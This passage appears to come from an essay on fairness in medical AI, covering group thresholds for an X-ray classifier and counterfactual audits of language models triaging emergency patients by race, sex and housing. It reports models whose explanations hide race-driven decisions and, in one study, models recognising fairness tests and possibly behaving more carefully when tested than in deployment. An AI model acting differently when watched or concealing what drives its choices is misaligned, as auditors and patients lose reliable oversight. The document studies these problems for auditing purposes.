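Priority avoids the objection because it never counts a loss as an improvement unless someone gains. But it may give less guidance than expected when applied to groups. To raise sensitivity in B to 80%, the hospital would have to find 24 more cases, which means flagging 120 people at 20% risk and raising 96 false alarms. Those false alarms harm other members of B. If the hospital gives both benefits and harms to B 1.5 times the weight, the decision stays the same. The weight matters only if A is also harmed, for example by longer waits for scans. Priority applied to individuals instead favours a lower threshold for everyone, because sick people are usually worse off than healthy people in either group.

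Maximin, the principle behind worst-group training, ranks models only by how well they serve the worst-served group. A model with sensitivities of 80% and 50% in two groups therefore ranks no higher than one with 50% in both. Zhang and colleagues solve this problem by also requiring that, under the chosen model, no group could do better without another doing worse.

Mittelstadt and colleagues' minimum rates are a version of sufficiency, which also avoids this problem. With a minimum sensitivity of 60%, the hospital would need to find eight more cases in B, which would add 32 false alarms, and could leave A unchanged. One familiar difficulty is choosing the minimum. The hospital could also let A's sensitivity fall from 80% to 60% and still comply. Combining the minimum with a ban on making any group worse off, as the designers of HEAL recommend for their score, would prevent that.

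Better data is the most attractive remedy because it can make the hard cases easier to detect. Suppose a second X-ray view splits the 200 low-risk people in B into 40 with a risk of 80% and 160 with a risk of 5%. The hospital would then find 72 of B's 80 cases, or 90%, and a flagged patient would be as likely to have the disease as before. If the second view helped A similarly, A's sensitivity would rise to 96%, and the gap would shrink from 30 points to 6 with both groups better off. If it helped only A's patients, the gap would grow, but strict equality would be a poor reason to withhold it.

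Better data would take time and money to collect. At one minute per image, a radiologist would need about 6,200 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work, to relabel MIMIC-CXR once. That radiologist would also miss some of what the original doctors missed, so the most useful labels would come from confirmed diagnoses. These take longer to collect and are missing for people who never came back. Meanwhile, the hospital could lower the threshold for the worse-served group until further false alarms would outweigh the benefit to that group's patients, and leave the other group's threshold unchanged.

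## Language models that triage patients differently by race

Language models learn from huge amounts of text and respond to written descriptions. Researchers can test whether a model would answer differently for a patient of another race by changing one word in the description. They can't run the same test on an X-ray classifier, because nobody can change a patient's race in an X-ray. Hospitals have begun to pilot language models for emergency triage. Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs life-saving treatment immediately) to 5 (stable and probably needs no tests or treatment).

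### The one-word test

Researchers gave a team of language models two versions of a case that were identical except that one described the patient as a White male and the other as a Black male. The patient was a 47-year-old man with a history of sudden cardiac arrest who came in with a fever two days after a medical procedure. The team assigned the White patient to triage level 3 and the Black patient to level 2.

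This is an individual-level test because it compares two descriptions of the same patient that differ only in the word for his race. The descriptions are clinically identical, so the test avoids the hardest part of individual fairness, which is agreeing on how similar two patients are. It still assumes that a patient's race is of no use to a doctor in assessing the case. It also leaves the patient's history unchanged, although a man who had been Black all his life might have had different care before he arrived.

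Averaging the results over many patients gives a finding about groups. Suppose two models each assess 100 cases, and every change is one level.

| | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Cases that change | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 8 | 3 | 11% | 0.05 levels |
| Model 2 | 20 | 20 | 40% | 0 |

Model 2 violates individual fairness far more often than Model 1, but its changes cancel out, so comparing averages would not reveal the problem. Model 1 is more consistent but is biased by race.

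Real models differ in the same way. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, swapped the patient's sex and first name in about 9,300 cases from a Boston emergency department. Nemotron-3-Super assigned a different urgency level after the swap in 43.8% of pairs, rating the woman and the man less urgent about equally often. When DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned different levels, it rated the woman less urgent about twice as often as the man. Yet its calibration, judged by who was later admitted to hospital, was nearly the same for women and men, so an auditor who checked only calibration would have missed the problem.

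Some changes are noise, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Researchers can measure this noise by repeating a case unchanged. Gemini-3-Flash changed its answer in 0.4% of repeats and 11.7% of swaps, so noise explains very little of the change it showed in swaps.

Doctors already tend to underestimate heart disease in women, so DeepSeek's shift is wrong on both the individual-level and group-level readings. The results for race are harder to judge because the shift often favours the disadvantaged group.

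### More urgent care, and more of other things

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the best-known study in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. Each case came in 32 versions that changed the patient's background but not the clinical details. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results from more than 1.7 million answers. The models sent patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often than they sent the reference group. All nine models showed these patterns, which no clinical guideline supported.

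The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than for other patients. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. It is difficult to call the extra recommendations generous, since a patient who would be glad to see a doctor sooner may not want a psychiatric assessment for a broken wrist.

### Twenty teams and 120 patients

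Developers increasingly combine several copies of a model into a team, hoping that discussion will correct individual mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion also removes racial differences. Each team had five copies of one of five models whose weights anyone can download (Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama). The copies answered alone, then revised their answers over two rounds, and a final step combined the answers into one decision.

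The four arrangements differed in which copies of the model could read each other's answers. In the first, every copy read all the others. In the second, the copies formed a ring and each read its two neighbours. In the third, they formed a chain and each read only the copy before it. In the fourth, all communication passed through a central copy. Testing five models in each arrangement gave twenty teams, and each team assessed 120 real emergency encounters three times. Each encounter had five versions, four that described the patient as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian and one that didn't mention race.

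In 57 of the 60 runs, the Black versions were triaged as more urgent on average than the White versions, and in the other three the averages were equal. The effect was small, between 0.019 and 0.069 levels for each team. The table shows four of the teams, each with about 360 pairs of decisions.

| Team | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ring | 20 | 13 | 0.019 |
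| Qwen3, all read all | 23 | 6 | 0.047 |
| Llama, chain | 22 | 0 | 0.061 |
| Mistral, all read all | 35 | 10 | 0.069 |

More than 85% of patients got the same urgency level whichever word described them. The figure of 57 out of 60 measures how consistent the direction of the difference was, not the share of patients affected. The runs also share 120 cases and five models, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 independent tests. Still, noise should produce differences in both directions about equally, and Llama's teams never gave the White version the more urgent level.

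The Hispanic versions were rated more urgent than the White ones in 19 of the 20 teams, and the Asian versions in 18. This could be because the word "White" made a case look less urgent, or because each of the other words made it look more urgent. Wang and colleagues' results can't show which, because they compare each group with White patients rather than with the version that leaves race out.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on children's cases and compared each labelled case with the same case without a label. When told that the child had stable housing, an older, smaller Qwen model rated 18% of cases less urgent and almost none more urgent. When told that the child was homeless, it rated about 16% more urgent and 3% less urgent. Comparing the two labels only with each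 other would have made the whole gap look like an effect of homelessness, when more than half of it came from the stable-housing label. The model showed no clear tilt by race, since "White" and "Non-Hispanic Black" each led it to rate slightly more cases less urgent than more urgent.

Wang and colleagues tested for differences by patient sex in only one model, Qwen3. They found none in the answers of copies working alone or in the team's final decisions. During the discussion, in the arrangement with a central copy, recommendations for imaging shifted towards men in all ten cases where the gap between men and women changed. The shift had disappeared by the final decision, so it is more a reason for further study than evidence of harm to patients.

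### How a team can pass and still be unequal

In the case of the man with a fever, all five copies of Qwen3 gave the White version level 3. For the Black version, three copies chose level 2 and two chose level 3. After one round of discussion, the two that had chosen level 3 for both versions switched to level 2 for the Black version, which increased the average difference between the versions from 0.6 levels to 1.

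A doctor reading either record would see a team agreeing on a reasonable decision, and the models' explanations would not reveal the effect of race. When Wang and colleagues asked the copies of Qwen3 and Mistral to give reasons, the final triage levels differed by race in 62 of 720 pairs. None of the 1,983 explanations the copies wrote in those cases mentioned race. Accuracy checks did not reveal the problem either, because the average error, measured against the levels in the hospital's records, was nearly the same for the Black and White versions.

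The one-word test finds the tilt in single models, so testing the members is useful, but their results don't predict the team's. Copies of Qwen3 in the chain started with a gap of 0.033 and ended with one of 0.064. If a hospital tolerated gaps up to 0.05, the members would pass but the team would fail. Whether the gap grew or shrank depended on both the arrangement and the model. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) also treats fairness as a property of the whole system, using a simulated triage in which two models negotiate.

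Telling the final step to ignore race, or removing race from the text it read, changed the gap by at most about 0.02. These corrections had little effect because the copies' numbers already reflected race. Warning every copy about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams. Removing race at the start closes the gap by definition, and it made almost no difference to accuracy when all the copies read each other's output.

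### Newer models and weaker signals

Other recent tests have found much less. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, varying only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. But a name is a weaker signal of race than the word "Black", and each domain had only 12 basic cases. The study could have missed a sizeable penalty when the models ranked triage patients.

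Vohra and Ravikiran also found that when models were asked what an obvious fairness test was for, they nearly always identified it as a fairness test. A model may behave more carefully in such a test than on a ward, so a good result is only partly reassuring.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used both explicit labels and names to indicate patients' race. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons across 17 models remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The few differences that held up within a single model favoured Black patients. The choice of model mattered far more, since the same White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model. Two patients with the same pain could get very different treatment because their hospitals had bought different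 software, and comparing patients by race would not reveal this.

There is too little evidence to tell whether ChatGPT Health, a service that members of the public use directly, triages patients differently by race. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), the service gave too little urgency in 19 of 112 answers about Black patients and 16 of 112 about patients whose race the text left out. The data are compatible with Black patients having anywhere from half to more than seven times the odds of under-triage. More alarmingly, in the same test, 33 of 64 answers about two emergencies that were still developing, an asthma attack and a complication of diabetes, told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to hospital at once. This would fail a standard of sufficiency even if the service treated patients of every race equally.

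These studies don't contradict Wang and colleagues, who used different models, explicit labels and no significance tests. Together they suggest that some models do triage patients differently by race, but that the difference is usually small and hard to predict without testing the exact system a hospital plans to use.

### When the disadvantaged group is seen sooner

If a model sends a Black patient to a doctor before a white patient with the same symptoms, it violates individual fairness. Wang and colleagues consider this a harm whichever group it favours, because care then depends on who the patient is rather than what they need. Social justice requires considering more than individual fairness. In *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health*, Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe a right that includes both freedom from discrimination and special attention to marginalised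 groups, and in this case the two conflict.

The shift might correct undertreatment. Research that Young and Matthews cite in *EQUITRIAGE* found that African American patients got less urgent triage levels and waited longer than matched white patients. Suppose nurses also record Black patients' symptoms as milder than they are. A Black patient would then be sicker than a white patient with an identical note, much as Black patients were sicker than white patients with equal costs in the care-management algorithm. A model that gave the Black patient a more urgent level would be more accurate, and it would not violate individual fairness, because the two patients are not equally sick.

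That is possible, but nobody has shown it for these models. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) warns that differences in human triage are hard to interpret, because structural racism also affects patients' access to care before they arrive. The models' own mistakes give the idea some support. When all copies read each other, Llama's team gave 53% of cases a less urgent level than the hospital had, and only 12% a more urgent one. If a model underrates most patients, raising the urgency level for some of them will often be right, but the white patients it underrates need the same correction.

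A model's errors also cannot reliably cancel out nurses' errors. If nurses underrate the urgency of 5 in 100 Black patients and a model overrates it for 5 in 100, the averages will match those of white patients, but some Black patients will still wait too long unless both errors affect the same five people.

### Who waits longer

Second, the shift may waste scarce capacity. Suppose six patients are waiting for one doctor, who spends 15 minutes with each. If the last patient moves to the front, she is seen 75 minutes sooner and the other five each wait 15 minutes more. The total wait is the same, so the change does good only if her time matters more than theirs. It clearly does if she has sepsis and they have sprains, but if one of them is having a heart attack, the extra wait could be disastrous.

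If all six patients are equally ill, a maximiser has no reason to prefer either order. Powers and Faden would have a reason to put her first if she also lacked security, education or a say in her own life. But the word "Black" is a poor guide to whether she lacks these things. The five people she passes may include a homeless white man, or other Black patients. In a hospital that serves mostly Black patients, most of those who wait longer will probably be Black too, because the shift moves only a few people in every hundred.

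When the department is quiet and a doctor is free, nobody waits longer, so the objection nearly disappears. The only remaining concern is that unnecessary tests and admissions can harm the patient who gets them.

### The same assumption in another queue

The third possibility is that the shift reflects a stereotype. A model might have learned from its training text to associate Black patients with worse illness, less support at home or a greater chance of complications. Any of these associations could raise a patient's priority in triage but count against the same patient in a decision about who is likely to do well after an expensive operation.

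Some evidence suggests that the direction of the bias can reverse. *When AI Decides Who Gets an Organ* describes a simulated liver transplant committee of AI agents that disadvantaged patients by sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intolerance* that stigmatising language in medical notes skews language models' decisions. If doctors use such language more often about some groups, a model could treat those patients worse even if the notes don't mention race.

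In *Disparity Laundering*, all five models also recommended slightly more laboratory tests, imaging, admissions and pain relief for Black patients on average, while mental health referrals showed no consistent direction. This looks more like a general tendency to recommend more care than like the psychiatric stereotyping in Omar's study, though it doesn't rule out a harmful association in some other task.

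### Facts that would decide it

Before any patient was affected, a hospital could run a silent trial, testing each new case with and without the patient's race and recording whose triage level changed. At the rate for Qwen3's team in the table, 2,500 patients would produce about 200 changes. The hospital could then follow those patients and the ones they would have overtaken. If patients moved up because of the race label needed intensive care or emergency surgery more often than those they passed, the label would be correcting the order in which patients were seen. If they went home with nothing serious just as often as those they passed, it would be delaying others for no medical reason.

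The hospital would also have to work out how much longer everyone else would wait, by race, income and severity of illness. It would have to test the same labels in any other decision it wanted the model to make, because a shift that helped sick patients at triage could still be unacceptable in a model that also advised on transplants.

In their work on pain, Young and Matthews summarise a study that used patients' outcomes in this way. In that study, mentioning a psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use led models to reorder patients harmfully, but mentioning race, language or insurance did not. If that holds elsewhere, a hospital that tests only for race will miss the patients at greatest risk.

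Until a hospital has such evidence, leaving race out of the text is probably the better choice. Doing so reduces accuracy only slightly, and a shift that nobody chose is a poor way to correct an injustice. Omitting race may not be enough, however. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) reports that other details in a record can carry the same bias. The hospital should also keep recording race separately, or it won't be able to tell whether patients of one race are waiting too long. If Black patients are, it can retrain staff, have a second nurse review borderline cases, or openly adopt a rule that gives some patients priority. Patients could know about such a rule and challenge it, which they can't do with a tendency hidden in a model.
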